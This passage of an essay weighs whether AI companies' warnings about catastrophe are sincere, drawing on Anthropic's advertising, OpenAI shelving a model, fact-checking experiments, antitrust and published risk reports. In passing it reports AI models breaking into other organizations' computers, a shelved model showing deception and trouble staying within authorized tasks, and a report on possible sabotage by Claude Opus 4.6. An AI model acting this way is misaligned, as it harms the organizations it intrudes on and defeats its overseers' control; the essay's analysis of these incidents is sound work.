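Private statements should help answer this, because executives have less reason to exaggerate their fears for publicity in private. According to Coxon, executives express more fear privately than in the press, which counts against the view that the warnings are promotional. An AI company employee gave similar evidence around the end of 2023, when a journalist asked whether the founders took the risk seriously. The employee had discussed it in "very private settings" and thought it was usually "quite a genuine concern."

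Baker said that several people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's chief brand and communications officer called this "Complete and utter nonsense," though Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed it. Even if Amodei did make the prediction, his warnings could be sincere, since expecting AI to concentrate power that much could be a reason to fear it.

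Executives also have reasons to please people in private, including their own staff. A forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, asks Anthropic's employees to suppose that their leaders cared more about winning the race with China than about extinction, and had to hide this because the employees cared about extinction. It then asks how likely the employees would be to see the same evidence. On that theory, the warnings are a way to keep researchers. This is more plausible than the idea that the warnings sell subscriptions, because the researchers are hard to replace and many of them worry about extinction.

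A warning is also more believable if the company gives something up because of it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes how Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, questioned Anthropic's record in October 2026 and how Amodei responded. Calvin's criticisms included $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a new version of the company's safety policy that dropped its promises to slow down or stop on its own. Amodei cited, among other things, Anthropic's strict filters on biological questions, its delay of a model called Mythos, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its dispute with the Pentagon.

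Mowshowitz agrees that the things on Amodei's list cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced it to act. Some items on the list also have an ordinary commercial or political explanation. Refusing Chinese customers, for example, pleases many officials in Washington. The biological filters are better evidence of sincerity. They presumably annoy some legitimate scientists, and a company that only wanted to make its models sound dangerous could have published the warning and kept the filters weak. Fear of lawsuits might still be part of the reason for the filters.

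Calvin's items differ in the same way. Anthropic's stated strategy is to stay at the frontier to set an example for other developers, so its purchases of vast amounts of computing power don't show whether it fears AI. Dropping the promise to stop is more troubling, because the promise would have been hardest to keep if Anthropic's warnings had turned out to be right. Amodei's defense is that the company needed flexibility.

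### Different words for different audiences

Anthropic's prospectus was vaguer about extinction than its executives had been, the opposite of what one would expect if its warnings were mainly a pitch to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, remarked on how the company's message to investors differed from the rest of its rhetoric. Anthropic also passed up the chance to portray its models as dangerous after they broke into other organizations' computers. It wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals," though it later walked the letter back.

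This inconsistency is hard to explain if the warnings are simply promotional, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is sincere. A company that told each audience what it wanted to hear might well talk to its researchers about extinction and to its shareholders about growth, and describe a break-in as a configuration error when Congress asked about it.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, tried to measure this kind of difference on a larger scale, using responses to the European Commission's consultation on AI rules between February 2020 and April 2021. Of 857 submissions, 348 included both a written text and answers to survey questions about safety, rights and whether AI systems can explain their decisions. A language model scored the texts from 0 to 5 for concern about the same three subjects. Five separate runs produced almost identical scores,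 but the scores correlated only weakly with the survey answers, at just 0.03 for safety.

The 38 business associations showed more concern in their texts than in their survey answers, by one point on a standardized scale, while the 15 public authorities showed less, by 0.7 points. This could suggest that businesses exaggerate their fears in public. The paper mentions Anthropic as an example of a company that emphasizes catastrophic risk while presenting its own safety framework as a model.

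Batzdorfer and Santagiustina warn against that conclusion. They say their measure can't establish strategic intent, because differences in expertise, in the conventions of such documents or in how people understood the task could produce the same pattern. They had asked the model whether a text talked about safety risks, whereas survey respondents said how concerned they were. A trade association that spent three pages arguing that existing law already deals with safety risks might therefore score high. They also don't treat the survey as the truth about what anyone believed. Respondents' survey answers went to the Commission along with the texts, so they weren't answering in private.

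The scores also compare each group with the rest of the sample, so a business association could get a one-point gap without exaggerating if its text sounded average and its survey answers were unusually relaxed. The consultation closed before ChatGPT existed, so it provides very little evidence about how frontier developers talk about extinction.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

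Holding back a finished model costs money, so this decision is better evidence of concern about catastrophe than a speech about safety. The evidence is still not very strong, because a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a defective product. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems two months earlier, and a second incident could have led to lawsuits and driven away customers, so even an executive who dismissed the risk of extinction might have made the same decision.

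The delay also seems to have been short. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November 19, when *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described early user feedback as unpromising. If the new model replaced the old one in OpenAI's plans, the company lost a month or two of sales. OpenAI said in November that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. That claim would be more persuasive if such delays happened repeatedly, particularly if OpenAI held back a model that customers would have liked.

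OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident is somewhat stronger evidence. The company paused parts of its training for two weeks, and Kahn reported in August that some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it added safety controls. Ordinary quality control explains the pause less well, because no customer could complain about a model that was still in training. But the incident was already public, and OpenAI had to show it was doing something.

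### Asking for a slowdown before selling shares

Amodei's September call for a slowdown was badly timed for promoting Anthropic's share offering. It came less than ten weeks before the shares began trading, which can raise suspicion, but the legal limits on publicity before an offering already applied to the company. A company's value also depends on how fast investors expect it to grow, so asking the government to slow its main activity is unlikely to raise its share price.

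A cynic could reply that Amodei asked for rules that would bind everyone. A slowdown might keep Anthropic among the leaders while giving it time to earn money from its existing models. But Anthropic had also promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power, so a slowdown would hurt it unless customers used enough of that power to pay for it. Self-interest could therefore have been a reason to support a slowdown or to oppose one.

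The other people who called for a slowdown were in different financial positions. Hassabis had no share offering to promote, because Google's parent company has been publicly traded since 2004. Musk's SpaceX had finished its offering in June, and OpenAI hoped to go public, but not until 2027. Since they all supported the same request within weeks, a shared motive is a better explanation than the timing of Anthropic's offering. That motive could be fear after a summer of security incidents, but the offering dates can't rule out an interest in rules that protect companies already at the frontier.

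In a second essay in November, Amodei set out what he wanted from legislation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, Amodei also described steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. Those steps are better evidence of his sincerity than his requests for legislation, because a company that restrains itself alone may lose customers to its rivals.

### The "hard questions" advertisement

In July 2026 Anthropic put these fears into an advertisement for Claude, titled *There's hope in hard questions*. Hall (2026), in *Mother’s new Anthropic ad*, reported that the film was by the agency Mother, which had just won a Grand Prix at Cannes for earlier work for Anthropic. According to Сизов (2026), in *Найновіша реклама Anthropic лякає людей*, it opens on a burning house and moves through still pictures that include a crowd under facial recognition, a homeless person asleep on the street and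 rows of gravestones. Voices ask whether people can trust AI and who will hit the brakes if necessary.

Altman posted that he had taken Anthropic's ad for satire and had looked for signs that the account was fake. Landymore (2026) gave his interpretation of the ad in his title, *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. Nield (2026) summarized the range of reactions in the headline *Either 'profoundly beautiful' or 'dystopian marketing slop'*. Several critics objected to a shot that appeared to show Arlington National Cemetery, where American soldiers are buried.

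Investors may have been part of the audience. Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck comments on Anthropic's new ad* (2026) links to an *Inc.* article whose headline suggested that investors might see the ad as a pitch for an offering that would value Anthropic at $965 billion. In its comparison with airlines, Gioino's *Fortune* article similarly argued that Amodei's warnings had worked on investors, engineers and business buyers, whatever their effect on everyone else.

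The film doesn't fit Serazio's theory well, because it promotes responsibility more than power. Сизов describes a familiar technique in which a brand acknowledges the damage its industry does to look like the company best able to prevent it. The film's questions do reflect real worries. Fast Company Middle East reports that the campaign's website lets visitors hear questions people asked Anthropic in its research, which had more than 120,000 participants.

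But asking viewers who will hit the brakes doesn't commit Anthropic to anything. Viewers don't learn how likely the company thinks a disaster is or what would make it stop. Anthropic had partly addressed that last point with a pledge to pause training, but it dropped the pledge in February.

A month after the film came out, Amodei wrote that "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" would not win back the public's trust (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought talk of curing cancer had become a cliché that most people found deceptive. He was rejecting cheerful advertising, so he didn't contradict the film. But if people distrust promises because companies use them to sell things, they may come to distrust warnings for the same reason.

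Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to using the risk of catastrophic AI to promote a brand, and there is good reason to agree with him. Listeners learn nothing about the danger from a warning that a company would have issued whether or not the danger was real, and each commercial that uses the danger to sell subscriptions makes people more likely to take other warnings as promotion. Anthropic gets any resulting sales, but listeners may also become more suspicious of researchers who give the same warning and have nothing to sell.

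## How could audiences reward accurate statements about advanced AI?

Baum proposed countering misleading claims about superintelligence by increasing the rewards for accurate ones. He preferred preventing falsehoods to correcting them, because people find it hard to forget a claim once they have heard it. In experiments that Baum describes, people read that volatile chemicals had started a fire, and then learned that there had been no chemicals. They could repeat the correction when asked, but still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story. A company may therefore keep some of the benefit of an exaggerated claim even after withdrawing it.

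### Baum's strategies

The gentlest strategy is to educate people with large audiences. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute compares AI researchers who don't study superintelligence to television weather forecasters, whom many viewers trust on climate change even though their expertise is in short-term weather. Baum thinks it may be more productive to approach undecided people than those already spreading a false claim.

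Baum proposes that advocates persuade the public to want accurate messages about superintelligence, so that companies design their advertising to supply them. He gives only this outline. Persuading the public looks like the harder step, since most users in Zou's survey didn't know whether their own assistant trained on their conversations. A few large buyers might be easier to recruit than millions of subscribers. A bank, for example, could ask every bidder for a contract to state its view of the risks and give its evidence, and mark down any bidder that left the answer blank.

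Where persuasion fails, Baum suggests making falsehoods embarrassing. He relies on the political scientist Brendan Nyhan's study of two American debates about healthcare. In the 1990s Betsy McCaughey, a scholar and politician, spread the false claim that President Clinton's plan would stop people from keeping their doctors. Her writing won wide praise and a National Magazine Award. When she later helped start the false story that President Obama's plan would create government "death panels", critics attacked her heavily, and Baum thinks this probably reduced the story's spread. The effect must have been limited, since Nyhan titled his study *Why the "Death Panel" Myth Won't Die*.

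In the case of superintelligence, Baum proposed spreading the message that "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI." Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, had written that as far as he knew there were no projects to build AGI. A survey had found 45, including one at Harvard. This error was easy to expose because anyone could count the projects. Most disputes about superintelligence can't yet be settled that way.

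Baum considered employees an especially promising source of pressure, citing the campaign by Google's staff against Project Maven. He also wanted journalists to cover different debates. Reporters often gave equal room to "both sides" on whether tobacco causes cancer or people are warming the planet, even though one side was plainly wrong. Covering debates about nuclear power or carbon taxes would still give them a disagreement to report, without treating the cause of warming as an open question. For superintelligence, he suggested debates about the role of regulation or the values AI should promote.

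The comparison with climate change is imperfect. Baum himself says that experts disagreed in 2018 about whether superintelligence was possible and how dangerous it would be. An editor who skipped those questions would have favored one side of a real dispute.

Journalists may also care less about demand than Baum's plan for companies assumes advertisers do. In a 2014 field experiment reported in *Why do journalists fact-check?* (Graves, Nyhan and Reifler, 2016), messages about the high status and journalistic value of fact-checking led to more of it. Messages about audience demand were somewhat less successful.

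### What a flattering advertisement can teach

An audience that wants accurate messages may get flattering ones. Baum accepts this as a downside of spreading true information, although he concedes that it makes companies harder to hold accountable.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the audience already knows. An advertisement might warn that AI smarter than people could escape human control, then boast that its sponsor leads the world in preventing this. A viewer who had never heard of the danger learns about it from the warning. A legislator who already knew about it learns nothing new, and the boast may persuade her that the company needs no supervision, which could lead to weaker laws.

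Critics can sometimes make companies' statements less flattering without making them less informative. Kim and Lyon found that growing electric utilities overstated their emissions cuts much less where the Sierra Club had more members. But they could check the utilities' claims against certified fuel records, and there is no similar record of how much safer an AI developer's research has made the world.

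Baum's argument was also stronger in 2018, before warnings like Jacob Coxon's had reached so many people. Outsiders now lack details, such as which safety tests a model failed, and a flattering advertisement would leave those out.

### A warning letter to legislators

The main experiment behind Baum's case for reputational penalties is Nyhan and Reifler's *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (2014), which studied 1,169 state legislators in nine US states before the November 2012 election. All nine states had a local affiliate of PolitiFact, an organization that rates politicians' claims on a scale from "true" to "pants on fire".

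Nyhan and Reifler randomly divided the legislators into three groups of about 390. Between August and October, they sent one group three letters pointing out that PolitiFact was active in the state and that politicians who lie put their careers at risk, "but only when those lies are exposed." Each letter warned that legislators could lose their seats over a false statement, and included two sample "pants on fire" verdicts. A second group got letters that mentioned only a study of the accuracy of politicians' statements, to account for the possibility that people behave better when they know they are being studied. The third group got no letters.

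The researchers then counted the legislators who, before Election Day, received a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse or had their accuracy questioned in an article or blog post, either by its writer or by someone quoted in it. The plain letters made no detectable difference, so the figures below combine the legislators who got them with those who got no letter.

| Legislators criticized for inaccuracy | Sent warning letters | Sent plain letters or none |
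|---|---|---|
| By PolitiFact | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) |
| In an article or blog post | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) |

The warnings reduced the chance of criticism by about 1.6 percentage points, a relative reduction of 55%. That is a large effect for three letters, but it depends on only 27 legislators. If six more warned legislators had been criticized, the two rates would have been equal. The combined result was statistically significant in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.028), which tests only for improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just over the usual limit of 0.05. The difference in PolitiFact ratings alone was not significant.

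Baum writes that the warned legislators were significantly less likely to make false statements, which goes a little further than the data. Nyhan and Reifler counted public criticism rather than false statements, and PolitiFact rated only 26 of the 1,169 legislators during the study. The warned legislators appeared in about as many articles as the others, so they did not seem to speak less, but Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that these legislators may have made fewer specific claims.

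### Later experiments

The University of Macau's *Fact-checking as a deterrent?* (2023), the abstract of a talk, describes a later, similar experiment in which researchers gave legislators a comparable warning around Donald Trump's first impeachment trial and measured the accuracy of their tweets. They found limited evidence of any effect, even where local media had recently formed partnerships with fact-checkers. This doesn't clearly refute the original result, since the treatment and the measure both differed, but it does mean that a company shouldn't expect a warning alone to do much.

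An actual fact-check may have a larger effect. In *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) tracked the public statements of 55 mid-ranking members of the Italian parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly chose a politician who had said something false the week before, and then one of that politician's false statements. Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organization, published a verdict on it and tagged the politician on Twitter.

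The ten politicians had averaged 0.67 false statements a week. After a fact-check they made about 0.38 fewer, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. Some of the drop would probably have happened anyway, because someone chosen after a bad week is likely to have a better one next. Politicians who were eligible but not chosen also improved, though by less than half as much on average.

The fact-checked politicians didn't make more true statements. They seem to have talked less, making about 6.5 fewer statements a week out of 52, and a larger share of what they said was too vague to check. Their party colleagues didn't change their behavior, even though an online campaign had advertised each verdict around the parliament building. If companies react the same way, shaming one AI developer may do little to discipline the others.

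Ten people is a small sample, but the researchers found the same pattern when they added a pilot and an observational study, which brought the number of fact-checked politicians to 20.

### From politicians to AI developers

Nyhan and Reifler chose state legislators partly because the press rarely covers them, so one bad story makes up a large share of their coverage. Many legislators also have few staff and may read their own mail. OpenAI is in the news constantly and can pay people to deal with criticism, so one more hostile article probably matters less to it.

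A bigger difference is that PolitiFact can check a claim about last year's budget within days, whereas nobody can yet check whether AI will escape human control by 2035. A fact-checker who rated that forecast "false" would only be making a rival forecast. The threat of exposure can still apply to the present-day facts a developer offers to support a forecast. Thomas Bloom's reply to OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems, for instance, immediately discredited it. Exposure can also apply to sincerity, if a developer gives the public one estimate and its staff another.

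But developers, like the Italian politicians, can avoid being caught in errors by being vague. "Our safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests in testing" gives critics a specific claim to check, unlike "we take safety extremely seriously." If critics punish only the errors they can prove, they may push developers to replace numbers with slogans. To prevent this, audiences would have to penalize vagueness too, and published ratings of what developers disclose could help them do so.

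### The Pro-Truth Pledge

Baum also mentions the Pro-Truth Pledge, which commits people to 12 behaviors, such as checking a claim before sharing it and retracting what they can't verify. The evidence that it works is weak. Its creators evaluated it with the help of one outside researcher, according to The Conversation's *War on fake news could be won*. In an early survey, 24 signers scored their conduct on Facebook before and after signing, and the median score for their own posts rose from 4 to 4.5 out of 5. The survey had no comparison group, and people who sign a pledge and then volunteer to report on it are likely to think it worked. At least one signer, a candidate for Congress, did correct a post because of the pledge.

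Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* describes a study led by the psychologist Janis Zickfeld, which suggests that a suitably worded oath can make people more honest even without a penalty for breaking it. A company has no conscience, though its executives do, so the effect of a corporate pledge would depend more on the consequences of breaking it.

### Stating the danger together

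Participants in the GPT-4-era debate about candor discussed two documents a developer might publish. The simpler was a web page with its leaders' estimates of the risk. An invented example gave a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a billion people, and a 3% chance that the company's own AI would do so within five years. The page would also define terms such as "catastrophe" and "AI safety", and the company would link to the page whenever it used those terms. A company with very optimistic views could satisfy the request for such a page by publishing those views, because outsiders could then discuss a clear disagreement.

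The more ambitious document would explain why a company that thinks AGI could cause human extinction is trying to build it. It would describe the circumstances that made this seem the best course and name specific observations that would make the company consider stopping. OpenAI's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already explained why the company was building AGI, but one participant pointed out that it did not explain what would make the company stop.

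If developers put their reasons for continuing in writing, outsiders could test them. One common reason is that a rival would otherwise develop advanced AI first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September 2026 that a pause was impossible because China would not join it, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If China then offered to pause, a developer that had given this reason would have to explain why it was still continuing.

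One participant suggested that companies publish simultaneously, so that none would suffer for going first. In the earlier example, when the chance of exposure was one in ten, each company did best by copying its rivals. A company would therefore do worse by becoming candid alone, but if they all became candid on the same day, each would do best to stay that way.

A neutral party such as a university could arrange this by collecting the statements and publishing them only once an agreed number had arrived. The plan would fail if nervous customers moved to whichever company refused to take part, since each new signature would then make refusing more profitable. It is therefore most important that companies competing for the same customers take part.

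Readers would learn more if developers answered the same questions separately than if they signed a shared text. In 2023 Altman, Geoffrey Hinton, researchers from Google DeepMind and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its preface encouraged industry leaders to discuss the most severe threats openly, according to ZDNET's *AI leaders sign a statement to openly acknowledge the dangers of AI*. But the statement gave no probabilities and no reasons for building the technology, and the July 2026 letter was also vague. If five developers estimated the risk of extinction at 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 25% without seeing one another's answers, readers would know how much they disagreed and could ask the company at 2% what it knew that the others didn't.

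Even a vague statement can make it easier for individuals to say more. Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI signed the July letter and then went much further, comparing the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction."

### The antitrust worry

American antitrust law forbids some agreements between competitors almost automatically, such as those to fix prices, limit output or divide up a market. Good intentions are a poor defense. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes a case in which engineers argued to the Supreme Court that price competition between them was unsafe. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of antitrust law. The report adds that some cooperation between competitors is legal, and that joint work by AI companies can benefit consumers if the companies take the right precautions.

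Uncertainty about the law can discourage even legal cooperation. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that the possibility of a legal case may be enough to deter companies. The paper notes that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law permits. The kinds it lists as useful include sharing accident reports and agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold.

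A set of opinions about risk should be fairly safe legally, because it doesn't limit what anyone makes or sells. Conditions for stopping training are more dangerous, because if every developer announced the same ones on the same day, a customer might well call that an agreement to limit output.

Four consumers made a similar accusation in September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies paid subscribers as the people a slowdown might have harmed.

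*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. They quoted Amodei as writing that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman as saying that OpenAI would not wait for one. Companies can support the same policy without agreeing to anything, so the suit may fail. But it gives company lawyers a reason to ask executives to say less about slowing down.

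AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but suggested a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argued that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law is enough or agencies should issue clearer guidance.

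Developers could publish risk estimates without such a broad exemption. They could answer separately, leave out prices, release dates and plans, and ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would object. Each developer could publish its conditions for stopping independently and at a different time. The first to do so would again face a penalty, but only for that part of the message.

### How punishment can backfire

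Critics who shame a developer may lose the chance to influence it in private. Baum warns that criticizing people who may be building superintelligence could make them less willing to accept help with safety, although some might become more willing. An outside expert who tests a developer's unreleased models has to weigh a public complaint against the problems she might fix privately if the company keeps inviting her back. Critics can also get a reputation for negativity or for wanting to restrict free speech.

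Some targets of criticism enjoy the attention. Baum cites a warning to climate scientists not to debate professional deniers, who tend to be better at arguing on television despite having worse arguments. An executive who has built a following by mocking fears about AI might similarly welcome an angry reply from a safety researcher.

Audiences may also reward statements that match what they already believe. *Politicians' misinformation, its correction and partisanship in Italy* reports survey experiments in which corrections generally reduced agreement with false statements, but people were more likely to resist correction when the falsehood came from a politician they liked. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype will probably find a dismissive executive honest, and someone who fears extinction will probably think the same of Coxon.

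*Partisans neither expect nor receive reputational rewards for sharing falsehoods over truth* (Ghezae, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports that people with strong political loyalties don't gain status by spreading falsehoods. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* describes six experiments in which 951 people used simulated social networks. When other users could mark posts with "trust" and "distrust" buttons, participants became better at sharing true posts rather than false ones. But the researchers knew in advance which posts were true. Users who pressed "trust" on a forecast about superintelligence would often be recording their own opinion.

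Perhaps the worst danger of punishing companies for admissions is that they learn not to make them. Critics can quote a failed safety test that a developer publishes, but they have no such result to quote against a rival that ran no tests. Senator Moreno could hold three alarming statements against Anthropic because its current and former staff had made them in public.

### When praise for candor would work

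Suppose a developer discovers that one of its safeguards has failed. If it reports the failure, it loses $100 million in business. If it keeps quiet, it loses $400 million if someone exposes the failure and nothing otherwise. Reporting pays only if the chance of exposure is greater than 100/400, or 25%. If customers and officials penalized companies half as much for failures they reported themselves, reporting would lose the developer $50 million and the threshold would drop to 12.5%.

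Forgiving the failure completely would be a mistake, because a company that could avoid any penalty by confessing would have less reason to prevent the next failure. With a 20% chance of exposure, silence has an expected cost of $80 million. A $60 million penalty for confessing would make confession cheaper than silence and still give the company a reason to prevent failures.

This kind of leniency works only if silence carries some risk. Audiences could increase that risk by asking every developer the same questions and treating a refusal to answer as a bad sign. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, many people weren't suspicious enough of silence until they got repeated feedback, so professional buyers and regulators would probably have to do most of this.

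Audiences would also have to praise reassuring statements when the evidence supports them, giving a well-supported risk estimate of 1% as much credit as a well-supported estimate of 25%. If journalists and recruits praise only frightening estimates, developers will learn to provide them, and a company with good evidence that some danger is smaller than people think will have little reason to publish it.

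Audiences should praise statements that a careless or insincere company would find hard to copy. Any executive can say that AI might kill everyone, but publishing a failed test in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it is harder and requires the developer to give something up.

Finally, the praise has to come from someone the developer needs. Managers can ignore a blogger who admires their honesty, but would find it harder to ignore a bank that chose their model because they had published its failures, or a sought-after researcher who gave the same reason for taking the job.

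## How can outsiders check and rate developers' statements?

A bank that wants to reward candid developers must be able to identify them. How easily it can do so depends on who holds the evidence for a statement and how long the bank would have to wait to find out whether the statement is true.

A claim about present facts is already true or false when a developer makes it. The company's records show how many people work on safety, or whether a model could reach the internet during a test. Outsiders rarely see those records, so they depend on an auditor, a leak or a second record that the company can't easily influence, such as the certified fuel data that exposed the electric utilities.

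Outsiders can rerun some tests, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests. A customer who reruns a test and gets the same high score therefore can't tell whether the model solved the problems or had already seen the answers. If the company hasn't released the model, outsiders can't rerun the test.

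Outsiders have to wait to see whether a developer keeps a promise, and they should keep a copy of the promise in case it changes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Someone who read only the current policies would find no broken promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes comparison somewhat easier because it commits the company to publishing safety goals, grading itself on them and keeping old versions online. In April, Anthropic announced that it had met its goals of launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention, but outsiders mostly have to trust the company's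 account of both.

Outsiders can check a forecast only if it gives a date and an event that everyone would recognize. In July 2023 Dario Amodei warned Congress that AI could enable people to create bioweapons within two to three years. That period ended in July 2026. People can disagree about whether the meaningful help described in Anthropic's prospectus makes the warning true, and a forecast that something "could" happen is hard to disprove. Sam Altman has said that by the end of 2028, data centers could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do, but there is no agreed unit for measuring intellectual capacity.

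Probability forecasts are also hard to check against a single outcome. If a forecaster gives each of 40 events a 25% chance, about ten should happen, and a very different number would be evidence of bad judgment. Outsiders can't test a forecast of human extinction this way because extinction can happen only once, so they can only examine the evidence behind the forecast and whether the forecaster believes it.

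### Risk reports

Much of that evidence is inside the companies. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, an essay from an AI safety research group, proposes that developers publish it in a risk report. The report would contain all the significant private information that a reader needs to estimate the current and near-future risk of catastrophe at the company. It would cover:

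- whether the company followed its own safety commitments, and how well they worked
- incidents, including misaligned behavior, security breaches and mistakes that would matter more with stronger models
- interviews with employees about the risks and what they expect next
- dangers that the company doesn't have enough evidence to rule out

The report wouldn't have to put a number on the risk. Readers could form their own estimates, which is useful because experts disagree so much.

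The essay's author prefers a risk report to a safety case, which is a company's argument that its system is safe enough to use. If eight tests of a model are reassuring and two are not, a researcher who has to write a safety case will look for reasons to discount the two, especially if everyone knows the company will release the model anyway. Someone compiling a risk report is supposed to set out the best arguments on both sides. The author also considers current safety policies so weak and vague that a report on whether a company complied with them would tell readers little.

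The main objection to risk reports is that they don't require a company to prove its work is safe. A company can avoid looking for bad news, so a report that only collects evidence may leave politicians thinking there is "no compelling evidence for risks." If the company had to prove safety and failed, the natural conclusion would be that it should stop. The author agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects them to write bad safety cases and doubts that a poor argument for safety would alarm anyone enough to act. A company could include a safety case in its risk report and let reviewers criticize it.

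A commenter on the essay doubted that calling the document a risk report would make its writers more willing to discuss extreme dangers. That seems right if the same employees write it under the same pressure, so much depends on the outside reviewers. The essay calls for publicly named experts with no financial ties to the company. They would check the work, ask for missing information and comment on the level of risk. They would also see what the company had redacted and say publicly whether the redactions followed its policy and whether they hid important evidence. Ideally, outsiders with the same access as employees would write the report themselves.

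Staff might then put less in writing, for fear that the outsiders would publish it. The author suggests starting with pilots in which the company keeps control of the information, and saving the full version for when AI can greatly speed up AI research or poses a plausible catastrophic risk.

Some information is too sensitive to publish but still useful to a smaller audience. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell governments about current and planned training runs, and report accidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities to governments, independent experts and other developers. Only developers that contribute would receive their rivals' reports. A company might admit a near miss more readily to a small group of specialists than to its customers, but the customers would then learn nothing about its honesty.

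### What Anthropic's reports revealed

Anthropic has come closest to putting the idea into practice. In a 2025 pilot, it showed the redacted passages to an internal review team and to METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). Its 2026 policy requires a risk report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and any internal ones it thinks pose significant additional risk. Since April the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review, and it can approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses.

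These reports differ from the Redwood proposal in that Anthropic writes them itself and gives its own verdict on each danger. That makes them partly safety cases. In February, for instance, it concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low.

METR (2026) reviewed that section and judged that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer choices too coarse, and noted that people tend to answer such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed in the end because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including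 METR's own tests. A rating based only on whether the conclusion held up would not have reflected the weakness of Anthropic's argument.

Outside review also seems to have improved what Anthropic published. METR saw an unredacted version of a separate report, which examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR also received a draft in March and expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the same lines. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that this draft generally represented the evidence clearly.

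Anthropic's 186-page August report included several things that a marketing department would have left out. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models also scored so high on its best task-based tests of whether they could automate research that the tests no longer revealed much. Anthropic also disclosed that it had built but not released a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

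Anthropic admitted that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had not noticed, and it retroactively downgraded its February verdict. That verdict was presumably sincere, but Anthropic had not checked one of the facts it depended on. METR's review of the February report could hardly have caught the mistake, because it covered the section on automated research.

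Mowshowitz had been skeptical of risk reports but changed his mind. His *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that the company revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose. He took this as a moderately good sign, provided that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it." Readers cannot see what a company leaves out. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, similarly concludes that the reports make Anthropic more transparent but still rely largely on what the company chooses to say.

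### The AI Safety Index

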